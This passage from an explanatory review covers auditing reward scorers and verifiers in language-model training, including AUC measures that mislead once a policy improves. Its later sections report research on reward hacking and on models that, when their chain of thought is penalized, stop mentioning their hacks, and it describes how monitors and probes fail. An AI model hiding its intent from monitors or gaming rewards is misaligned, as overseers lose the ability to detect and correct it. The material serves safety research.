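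The damage from the sufficiency scorer averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters, the precision of the stored weights and the length of training, and none accounted for the difference. For Phi-3.5-mini, better fine-tuning beforehand raised the damage from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087, presumably because a more capable policy can better exploit the scorer. Developers therefore can't use the formula to predict how much harm a given selection error will do.

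They also tested the models on five real access policies kept out of training. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. It had the highest combined score of the six models, 0.779, but the differences were within the margin of error. Real access policies often have few features, and if three out of four matter, citing all four gives a score of 0.86. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed that the model was citing irrelevant features, even though the scorer was accurate.

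These results come from one narrow task, in which rules over a fixed list of features determine every decision. The researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on their hardware. When they trained models on real access policies, the models learned too little for the researchers to measure the damage from each scorer.

### Checking a scorer before training on it

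Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error and its direction before training. In their original runs, they measured it on the training gates only after training, so they fitted the formula to results they already had. An earlier check on one fixed gate had given similar figures, including 0.208 for the sufficiency scorer and 0.504 for the decision-only scorer.

The language model judge underestimated the quality of the template explanations by 0.067 on average, but it overestimated the quality of the policy's own explanations before training, giving an average of 0.884 when the exact reward was 0.731. The direction of a scorer's error may therefore depend on the texts used to measure it. The researchers had informally expected hacking because of this overestimate, but none occurred.

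Selection error also can't be used to predict whether a policy will run out of training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give well-separated scores to one policy's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. A policy that often stated the wrong decision would have learned something from the decision-only scorer. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore add a short pilot run to measure how often all attempts at a request get the same reward.

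Few tasks have an exact reward to compare a scorer with, so another way to test a scorer is to look for wrong answers it accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers to simple problems and ran them through existing checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, which checks the format of commands to software tools, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A false positive rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a checker works unless it also accepts correct answers.

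The measured error also depends on how strong the attacker is. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models write faulty repairs for 49 real software bugs and checked whether they passed the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4 percent of the bugs accepted a repair that behaved differently from the correct one. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8 percent. Not every difference is a serious fault, and the stronger model's repair differed in a case described in the bug report for only 21.8 percent of the bugs. Rajan also ran every repair beside the correct one, which mattered because 31 percent of the supposed exploits were correct repairs when the attacker hadn't seen any of the correct repair.

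Finding such errors doesn't show that training will make them worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who led the Qwen work on PRMs) reports the experiment with incomplete unit tests that Gupta and Joshi summarize. Training reward was inflated, but held-out accuracy barely changed. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained policy and counted those that passed the task's original tests (about three) but failed a larger set of about a hundred. The counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set had real bugs. But the tests rewarded wrong programs as often at the start of training as at the end, so the policy was not learning to exploit them, at least within 400 steps on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

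A forecast of whether exploitation will grow must account for the policy. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies training with a cheap checker and occasional corrections from a more reliable one. It uses the policy's state before training to calculate the net advantage exploits would have after the planned corrections. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this advantage correctly predicted whether training would suppress the exploits.

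Without a more reliable checker, even a complete record of training can't show whether the responses a verifier accepts are correct. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier and policy. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and logs are identical, and no monitor that uses only those logs can distinguish the cases. Someone who reads the responses may be able to, if they know what is correct. Moya and colleagues also show that training can use correctness labels for a sample of accepted responses to make errors rarer and correct responses more common, if the correction outweighs the verifier's reward for errors.

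## Testing a scorer on the outputs of the model it trained

Gupta and Joshi advise measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own solutions, but training changes which mistakes the policy makes. Once a policy stops making a certain mistake, its outputs no longer contain the examples needed to test whether a scorer can detect it.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that when a scorer is tested on the outputs of the model it trained, a widely used measure of the scorer can fall to chance even though the scorer is as good as before. A developer who concludes that the scorer has got worse and retrains it on the model's new outputs may destroy a skill the scorer had.

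### Two kinds of failure

In one experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński used GSM8K with a stricter rule for success. The policy had to get the right answer (condition $M$) and put it in a box, a formatting command that marks the final answer (condition $F$). One small scorer judged the format and another judged correctness. They ranked the policy's solutions by the sum of the two scores, then trained the policy on pairs of high- and low-ranked solutions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked solution in each pair more likely relative to the lower-ranked one.

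Suppose a developer wants to know whether the format scorer still works after training, but has labels only for overall success. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve). Draw one success and one failure at random. The AUC is the chance that the scorer gives the success the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. (One minus the AUC is the selection error of Arunkumar and colleagues, computed only on pairs of this kind.)

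Every failure either violates $F$ or satisfies $F$ and fails $M$. Let $q$ be the share of failures that satisfy $F$. With probability $1-q$, the failure we draw has no box, and the scorer ranks the success above it with some probability $A_{\text{own}}$. With probability $q$, the failure has a box but a wrong answer, and the corresponding probability is $A_{\text{cross}}$. The AUC is the weighted average:

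$$\text{AUC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

The format scorer is meant to do well on $A_{\text{own}}$. $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares two boxed solutions, which a format scorer has no basis for telling apart, so $A_{\text{cross}}$ should be near 0.5. As the policy learns to use the box, $q$ rises and the weight moves from the first term to the second.

| GSM8K | Before training | After training |
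|---|---|---|
| Solutions that meet both conditions (%) | 30.2 | 64.7 |
| Solutions with a boxed answer (%) | 42 | 98 |
| $q$ | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| $A_{\text{own}}$ | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| $A_{\text{cross}}$ | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Measured AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |

The scorer detects a missing box as well as it did before, but its AUC has fallen to chance. (The formula gives 0.509 for the last column instead of 0.506 because the researchers compute the AUC for each problem and then average the results.) Most of the policy's improvement was also in formatting, since the share of correct answers, boxed or not, rose only from 60.1 to 64.8 percent.

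The learned format scorer did not cause the drop in best-of-16 accuracy after training. Selecting the best of 16 solutions by the sum of the two scores succeeded 73.6 percent of the time before training and 68.0 percent after it. When the researchers replaced the format scorer with an exact test for the box, the result was still 67.9 percent, so retraining the format scorer could not have helped.

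### A perfect checker also falls to one half

In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy designs small 3D-printed rocket engines. $F$ requires that a printer can make the design and that it fits in the available space. $M$ requires a mass close to a given budget. DPO raised the share of designs that met both conditions from 2.6 to 13.4 percent, and the AUC of the scorer for $F$ fell from 0.802 to 0.532. After training, $q$ was 0.970, $A_{\text{own}}$ was 0.966 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ was 0.519, so

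$$0.030\times0.966+0.970\times0.519=0.029+0.503=0.532.$$

A perfect checker of $F$ would do no better. It gives one score to every design that satisfies $F$ and a lower score to every design that doesn't. It therefore ranks successes above all the failures of $F$, so $A_{\text{own}}=1$, and ties them with all the other failures, so $A_{\text{cross}}=0.5$. Its AUC is

$$(1-q)+\frac q2=1-\frac q2,$$

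which is 0.515 when $q=0.970$.

At that point the AUC contains no information about $A_{\text{own}}$, even for a developer who knows $q$ exactly. Failures of $F$ contribute at most 0.03 to the total. A scorer that ranked all of these failures above the successes could still reach 0.532 if its $A_{\text{cross}}$ were 0.548. In general, $A_{\text{own}}$ can take any value from 0 to 1 when $q$ is at least as large as both the AUC and one minus the AUC.

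The change can come early in training. In a run with a different rule for building the pairs, $q$ rose from 0.34 to 0.95 within the first 250 of 1,500 steps, and by then the AUC had fallen to 0.54.

A low AUC doesn't prove that the scorer is fine, either. Cieślak and Łubiński trained another kind of design generator directly against their scorers. It learned to produce solid blocks that the scorer rated feasible with 99.99 percent confidence, although only 1.8 percent of them were feasible. The AUC was low again, this time because of reward hacking.

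### When the test favours a worse scorer

Developers also use such tests to choose between scorers. Suppose scorer $f$ is better at detecting failures of $F$, by $\Delta_{\text{own}}$, and scorer $g$ is better at separating the remaining failures from successes, by $\Delta_{\text{cross}}$. Subtracting one AUC from the other shows that $g$ gets the higher AUC whenever

$$q>q^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{cross}}}.$$

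For the engines, the perfect checker's AUC is 0.034 higher than the learned scorer's on failures of $F$ and 0.019 lower on the rest. The learned scorer therefore has the higher overall AUC when $q$ exceeds $0.034/0.053=0.64$. Here $q$ is 0.970, and the learned scorer's AUC is 0.532, against 0.515 for the checker. On GSM8K, the learned format scorer is worse than the exact test on both kinds of failure, so the exact test has the higher AUC at every value of $q$.

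The scorer that best predicts overall success has the highest possible AUC. If the output shows whether $F$ holds, this scorer can rank every output that fails $F$ last and use evidence about $M$ to rank the rest. A developer who repeatedly chooses the format scorer with the highest AUC will therefore gradually move toward a scorer of correct answers.

Cieślak and Łubiński looked for this reversal in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labeled with the emotions each one expresses. They defined $F$ as the absence of annoyance and $M$ as the absence of gratitude, so a "success" is a comment that shows neither. They trained simple word-count classifiers on one part of the data and tested them on 5,427 other comments, of which 320 failed $F$ and 350 failed only $M$, giving $q=350/670=0.522$. No policy produced these comments, so the mixture of failures is natural.

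They compared an annoyance scorer with a version deliberately contaminated by adding a gratitude scorer's score. The *F-AUC* in the table directly tests how well the scorer does its job. It is the chance that the scorer ranks a comment that satisfies $F$ above one that violates it, regardless of their status on $M$.

| Scorer | F-AUC | $A_{\text{own}}$ | $A_{\text{cross}}$ | AUC against overall success |
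|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance only | 0.679 | 0.665 | 0.238 | 0.442 |
| Annoyance plus gratitude | 0.570 | 0.589 | 0.765 | 0.681 |

The contaminated scorer is clearly worse at detecting annoyance but scores much higher on the test. The annoyance scorer's $A_{\text{cross}}$ is low, presumably because thankful comments sound even less annoyed than ordinary ones. The threshold $q^*$ is 0.126, well below the actual value of 0.522.

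The example is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose gratitude after searching through the emotions for a strong case. With their original choice, disapproval, the contaminated scorer led by 0.006, which is within the margin of error.

### Retraining the scorer on what is left

A wrong number does harm only when somebody acts on it, most obviously by retraining the scorer on fresh outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this retraining in a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The policies, Llama and Phi models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, received descriptions of a recording and a device, and chose the settings of a program that detects heartbeats. $F$ required a valid program within the device's limits on delay, computation and memory, and $M$ required accurate detection. Each policy wrote 16 candidates for each of 500 test requests.

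DPO nearly eliminated failures of $F$. Among the sets of 16 that contained both successes and failures, 13 percent of Llama's and 36 percent of Phi's contained no failure of $F$ before training. After training, all of Llama's and 64 to 72 percent of Phi's contained none.

The scorers for $F$ were a small neural network and a set of decision trees, trained on outputs from before DPO. Both had an F-AUC of 1.000. The researchers retrained them on the new outputs for half of the test patients and measured the monitored AUC on the other half, repeating this for ten random splits. They also measured the F-AUC on outputs that the untrained policies had written for those other patients:

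| Data for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labeled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, labeled for $F$ | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New outputs and as many old ones, labeled for $F$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining on labels for overall success harmed the scorers most. These labels mark many outputs that satisfy $F$ as bad, so the scorer also learns to predict $M$, and few of the new outputs contain violations of $F$ for it to learn from. With the trees, the retrained scorers were little better than chance. On outputs from a third model, Gemma, which was not used in the retraining, the F-AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51.

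Correct labels for $F$ avoided nearly all of the damage in three of the four cases. The exception was Llama with the trees, where almost every new example was labeled "satisfies $F$". A scorer can fit such data by accepting nearly anything, because the data has too few examples that fail $F$ to show where the boundary is.

The researchers then used each scorer as a filter in best-of-16 selection. After retraining on overall success, the selected program violated $F$ 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often and met both conditions 2 to 6 points less often. Some violations were unavoidable because about 15 percent of the sets contained no program that satisfied $F$.

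Retraining also didn't reliably improve the monitored AUC that had prompted it, which rose in two of the four cases and fell in the other two. Before the run, Cieślak and Łubiński had recorded six predictions, including that retraining would raise this AUC by at least 0.05 for Phi. That prediction failed. The other five held, including that retraining would harm the F-AUC and that adding old outputs would work.

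They also calculated that an automatic rule to retrain on overall success whenever the AUC fell by 0.05 or more would have replaced all four scorers and lowered the average F-AUC from 1.000 to 0.719. A rule based on the F-AUC for old outputs would never have triggered.

Every split showed harm, but the splits overlap and come from only 12 test patients, so they are not independent confirmations. The scorers were also tiny compared with a PRM or a language-model judge, and $F$ was a condition that a program can check exactly. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large scorer or train a policy against a retrained scorer.

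Statisticians had already described a similar loop in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020), which studies scores that predict an outcome and also prompt people to change it. If a hospital successfully treats the patients whom a score flags, a score refitted to the new records would rate such patients as low risk. The paper shows that with repeated updates of this kind, the scores can settle at values that predict their own effect, or they can swing between two values. Performance can worsen even when the fitting method improves.

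### Keeping a stock of failures

Testing each scorer on the failures it is supposed to catch fixes this. For the format scorer, the test compares successes with unboxed solutions and leaves out boxed solutions with wrong answers. Someone has to label the cause of each failure, which gets expensive as the policy improves. At $q=0.97$, a random sample of 100 failures contains about three that violate $F$, so finding 30 takes about 1,000 labels. Once the policy stops violating $F$, its outputs contain no such failures to find, and the developer needs ones saved from earlier.

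The same stock of old outputs protects the scorer during retraining, as the last row of the table shows. DeepSeek similarly mixes in 10 percent of older data when it retrains its reward model, but the ECG study used equal amounts of old and new outputs and did not test how few old ones would be enough.

What the stock contains matters more than its size. In a second experiment on the Reddit comments, the researchers kept all the comments without annoyance but varied the number of annoyed ones in the training data:

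| Annoyed comments in the training data | F-AUC |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.545 |
| 8, plus 80 random comments | 0.550 |
| 8, plus 80 annoyed comments | 0.606 |
| All 303 | 0.679 |

The 80 random comments included only four or five annoyed ones on average, so they added almost nothing. A developer who saves a random sample of old outputs may therefore save too few of the failures that matter, especially rare ones.

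New failures can also differ from old ones. When Cieślak and Łubiński asked one engine generator for designs outside the range of the original requests, the scorer's $A_{\text{own}}$ fell from 0.965 to 0.821. A stock of old failures would not have revealed this drop, and it can't contain an exploit that the policy discovers later. The stock only ensures that the scorer can still recognize old errors, so developers still have to examine current outputs for new kinds.

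### When the problem does not arise

The misleading AUC arises only when a scorer for one condition is tested against overall success on the policy's current outputs. It does harm when developers use it to choose, stop training or retrain that scorer. If they have trustworthy labels for $F$, they can measure the F-AUC directly, preferably on outputs that still include failures of $F$. PRIME, which updates its PRM on the policy's latest solutions, is a different case because that PRM is meant to predict whether the final answer is correct, which is also what its labels record.

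The AUC also stays informative if the policy doesn't master $F$. In an engine run that rewarded only the right mass, $q$ stayed between 0.28 and 0.41, and the AUC hardly changed. Even a large shift in the kinds of failure is harmless if the scorer can detect all of them. The engine scorer covers both printability and fit. In one run, training raised the share of printable but oversized designs among those that violated $F$ from 5 to 93 percent. The scorer's F-AUC was 0.983 because it detected both oversized and unprintable designs.

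Cieślak and Łubiński study a loop in which a fall in this AUC triggers retraining. They argue that the parts of this loop are already in use, since developers score rubric criteria separately, combine the scores into one reward, and update reward models on fresh outputs. They do not claim that any deployed system runs the exact loop.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that comes fairly close to testing a scorer on the outputs of the model it trained. One 8-billion-parameter model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics, and a smaller, fixed model grades the answers. When too many groups of responses earn high and nearly equal rewards, RACE pauses training the larger model to answer prompts and trains it to write rubrics instead. Such groups are common. In about a quarter of all groups, the eight responses had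 the same reward, and in 95.5 percent of those groups every response scored at least 0.8.

RACE does not use an AUC against overall success as its trigger, so the reversal that Cieślak and Łubiński describe doesn't directly apply. It also retrains on up to 2,048 saved pairs of responses that the old rubrics barely separated. But newer pairs gradually replace older ones, and nothing ensures that the saved pairs include mistakes the policy stopped making long ago. The old rubric's scores also determine which response in each pair counts as better, so if they rank a pair wrongly, training rewards the new rubric for repeating the error.

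## Penalizing written reasoning and then reading it as evidence

Reasoning models write a long passage of working, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they respond. Developers have other language models read this passage to find out how the reasoning model reached its response, for example whether it solved a programming task or only found a way to pass the tests. This is useful because a model that takes a shortcut often writes that it is doing so. A developer who finds such an admission may want to penalize it in training. But the penalty changes the text that the developer reads to check whether the penalty worked.

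### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which develops AI tools for reasoning, argued for supervising how a system works instead of what it achieves. People sometimes trust a result before they have seen anything similar succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

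Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for training AI systems this way. For some questions, such as the effects of a policy decades from now, outcomes arrive too late to train on. And if training doesn't use an outcome measure, the system has none to game. Their proposal requires breaking a task into short steps that each make sense alone, so that people can supervise them. They also expect pressure against this approach, because developers can almost always improve a given metric by training all the steps together on the final result. Doing so changes what the steps do until nobody can interpret them separately.

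Critics doubt that supervising written steps amounts to supervising the process. If a model does a lot of computation before writing a step, the supervisor sees only the product of that computation. The supervisor's approval is also an outcome that training can optimize, so explanations may become more persuasive and less accurate wherever the supervisor can't check them. Stuhlmüller and Byun partly anticipate this, since they want to limit the uninterpretable computation inside each component, but large reasoning models have no such limit.

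Another concern is that a good move in a long investigation may look pointless to a supervisor who hasn't followed the work, and a step that succeeds for reasons people don't understand would earn no reward. The critics do concede a narrower benefit, which is that training can't reinforce harmful actions for succeeding if it uses only a supervisor's opinion of a proposed step and never the step's real-world consequences.

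The process reward models in earlier experiments scored steps for mathematical correctness. When a scorer penalizes signs of misconduct instead, the policy can raise its reward by behaving better or by writing less about what it does.

### What fell by 61 percent

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Each figure measures something different:

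| Quantity | Change during training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Solution features associated with reward hacking | Up 26% | Their level at the start |
| Reward hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at the time |

A developer who tracked only the first quantity would have concluded that the penalty was working. That quantity would have been a reasonable gauge at the start, when the written reasoning mentioned almost 89 percent of the policy's hacks. By the end, the solutions showed more signs of hacking, but the reasoning mentioned it much less. Relative to those signs, hacking-related terms were 69 percent less frequent than at the start.

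A rough calculation suggests that much of the 61 percent fall came from fewer hacking-related words per solution, rather than from fewer openly discussed hacks. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, of which 112 were silent and 888 were open. If hacks rose by 26 percent, as the solution features did, there would be 1,260 at the end, with 459 silent and 801 open. Open hacks would have fallen by only about 10 percent, while silent ones quadrupled. If open hacks had instead fallen by 61 percent, to 346, the final silent share would imply a total of about 545 hacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 26 percent rise. The calculation is rough because the features are only signs of hacking.

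In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, since reinforcement learning often produces hacking without any penalty on the reasoning.

Google needed a way to recognize hacks from the solutions themselves to calculate what share of hacks were silent, because a developer who checks only the reasoning can't count hacks that don't appear there.

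### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* says more broadly that developers should train only on the final output, never on the reasoning or the results of a technique for analyzing it, because that technique "is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving."

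OpenAI had earlier reported a similar problem with a model in the same class as its o1 and o3-mini. Another language model could effectively detect the model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. But under strong direct supervision of their reasoning, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

Companies have found the rule hard to follow. OpenAI mistakenly gave graders access to the policy's reasoning in some training runs, then investigated whether this had made the reasoning less informative. It found no clear reduction but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

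This doesn't necessarily conflict with Google's result. A grader that can see the reasoning may still base its score almost entirely on the response, and so put little pressure on the reasoning. Google's run included a penalty aimed at shortcuts. A developer therefore needs to know how much the reasoning changed the reward, as well as how much of it the scorer saw.

Anthropic made a similar mistake while training Claude Mythos, exposing about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research warns that such incidents obscure how well aligned the models are. Someone who reads the reasoning may miss intentional misbehaviour or mistake it for unintentional behaviour. Future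 models could inherit the problem if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start their training. The damage to Anthropic's published claims was limited because its risk report didn't rely much on reading the reasoning.

### Acting on a monitor's verdict

Developers who are barred from scoring the reasoning still have to decide what to do when they detect a hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several options in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B without written reasoning, so their monitors examined the model's responses or internal activations. The findings therefore apply to chains of thought only by analogy.

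Their main task was programming with a known loophole in the tests, so they could count hacks without relying on a monitor. When they trained without a monitor, all the runs ended in reward hacking. When they penalized responses flagged by either a language-model judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, most runs still did.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flagged response lost 3 points. Against a simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy, a hack earns on average

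$$3.5-0.9\times3=0.8,$$

while an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35 percent of the time, earns

$$0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25.$$

Honest work earns more reward, and the same calculation gives this result for any accuracy above about 83 percent. The randomness of the errors matters, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. If a real monitor with 90 percent accuracy consistently misses one kind of hack, that kind earns the full 3.5 points every time. The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training.

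Evaluating the policy with a different judge didn't make the measurement reliable. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43 percent of its accuracy on the policy's responses, and three judges not used in training lost between 30 and 34 percent. The confidence intervals are wide, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges or their instructions may have been too weak. Still, a developer who switched to one of these judges for evaluation would have missed many of the same hacks.

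The researchers could separate two causes of probe failure by scoring the same responses twice, once with the trained policy's activations and once with the original model's. If a response scores 0.7 with the original model's activations and 0.4 with the trained policy's, the difference of −0.3 comes from changes inside the model, because the text is the same. They call this difference *representation drift*.

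One probe, trained on examples of the same loophole, prevented most hacking. But in runs with reordered training data, the drift averaged −0.32, so a low rate of hacking doesn't show that the monitor still works.

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor influenced the reward. They measured this influence as the average, over the first 20 training steps, of

$$\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}|+|r_{\text{correct}}|}.$$

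Stronger influence correlated with less hacking (−0.65) but also, for probes, with more representation drift. Weak penalties did not stop the hacking at all. With a penalty proportional to the monitor's score and twice the usual weight, 40 percent of runs degenerated into policies that returned only incorrect responses.

*Screening* is a gentler option that drops flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them, so the policy gets no direct signal to avoid what the monitor detects. Screening with probes produced no representation drift, but the policy still learned to hack in some runs, because hacks the probe had missed from the start stayed in the training data and received full reward. Screening with judges had no benefit.

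Using easier problems reduced hacking without a monitor, so the policy had no incentive to learn to evade one. On the easiest of three problem sets, 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100 percent on the hardest, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems give a policy more chances to earn reward without hacking.

The researchers combined these ideas in two other settings. In a medical chat task, where the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, the improvements worked with both probes and judges, and hacking fell to the level of a policy trained without that incentive. In a biography-writing task, a stronger and more sensitive judge suppressed invented facts, but a probe barely reduced them. No method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. All the experiments used one small model and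 loopholes that the researchers already knew. Developers facing unknown loopholes would find it harder to tell whether an intervention had worked.

### The price of leaving reasoning alone

If no scorer reads the reasoning, nothing directly corrects its errors. In the garden example, training on the answer key reinforces a false rule for the area of a square. Likewise, when a policy openly plans a hack and the hack succeeds, training reinforces the plan along with the result. In OpenAI's experiments, including a reasoning monitor in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimization was light. A complete ban on scoring reasoning during training prevents the damage from stronger optimization but also rules out this benefit.

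Developers can reduce this problem by distinguishing between private reasoning and submitted work. For example, a grader can check every step of a submitted proof, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, without scoring the chain of thought that came before it. This corrects errors in the proof but doesn't ensure that the private reasoning is sound.

Developers can also use what they learn from the reasoning to repair the task. If a policy's reasoning reveals a gap in the tests, closing the gap removes the reward for exploiting it, whether or not the policy mentions the exploit. By contrast, a penalty that applies only when the reasoning admits a hack gives unmentioned hacks a higher reward than admitted ones. Repair still uses information from the monitor, so it may favour hacks that the monitor misses, but it doesn't directly reward leaving a hack out of the reasoning. Wong and colleagues likewise consider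 better monitoring no substitute for careful design of the training tasks.

Leaving the reasoning unscored may not be enough to keep it informative. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues, who found that training against a monitor that sees only the output can also obscure the chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of how informative the reasoning is likely to be: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text before reinforcement learning tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become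 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Developers may also notice such a change late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes preparations for losing the ability to monitor models through their reasoning. The company expects to rely next on AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.
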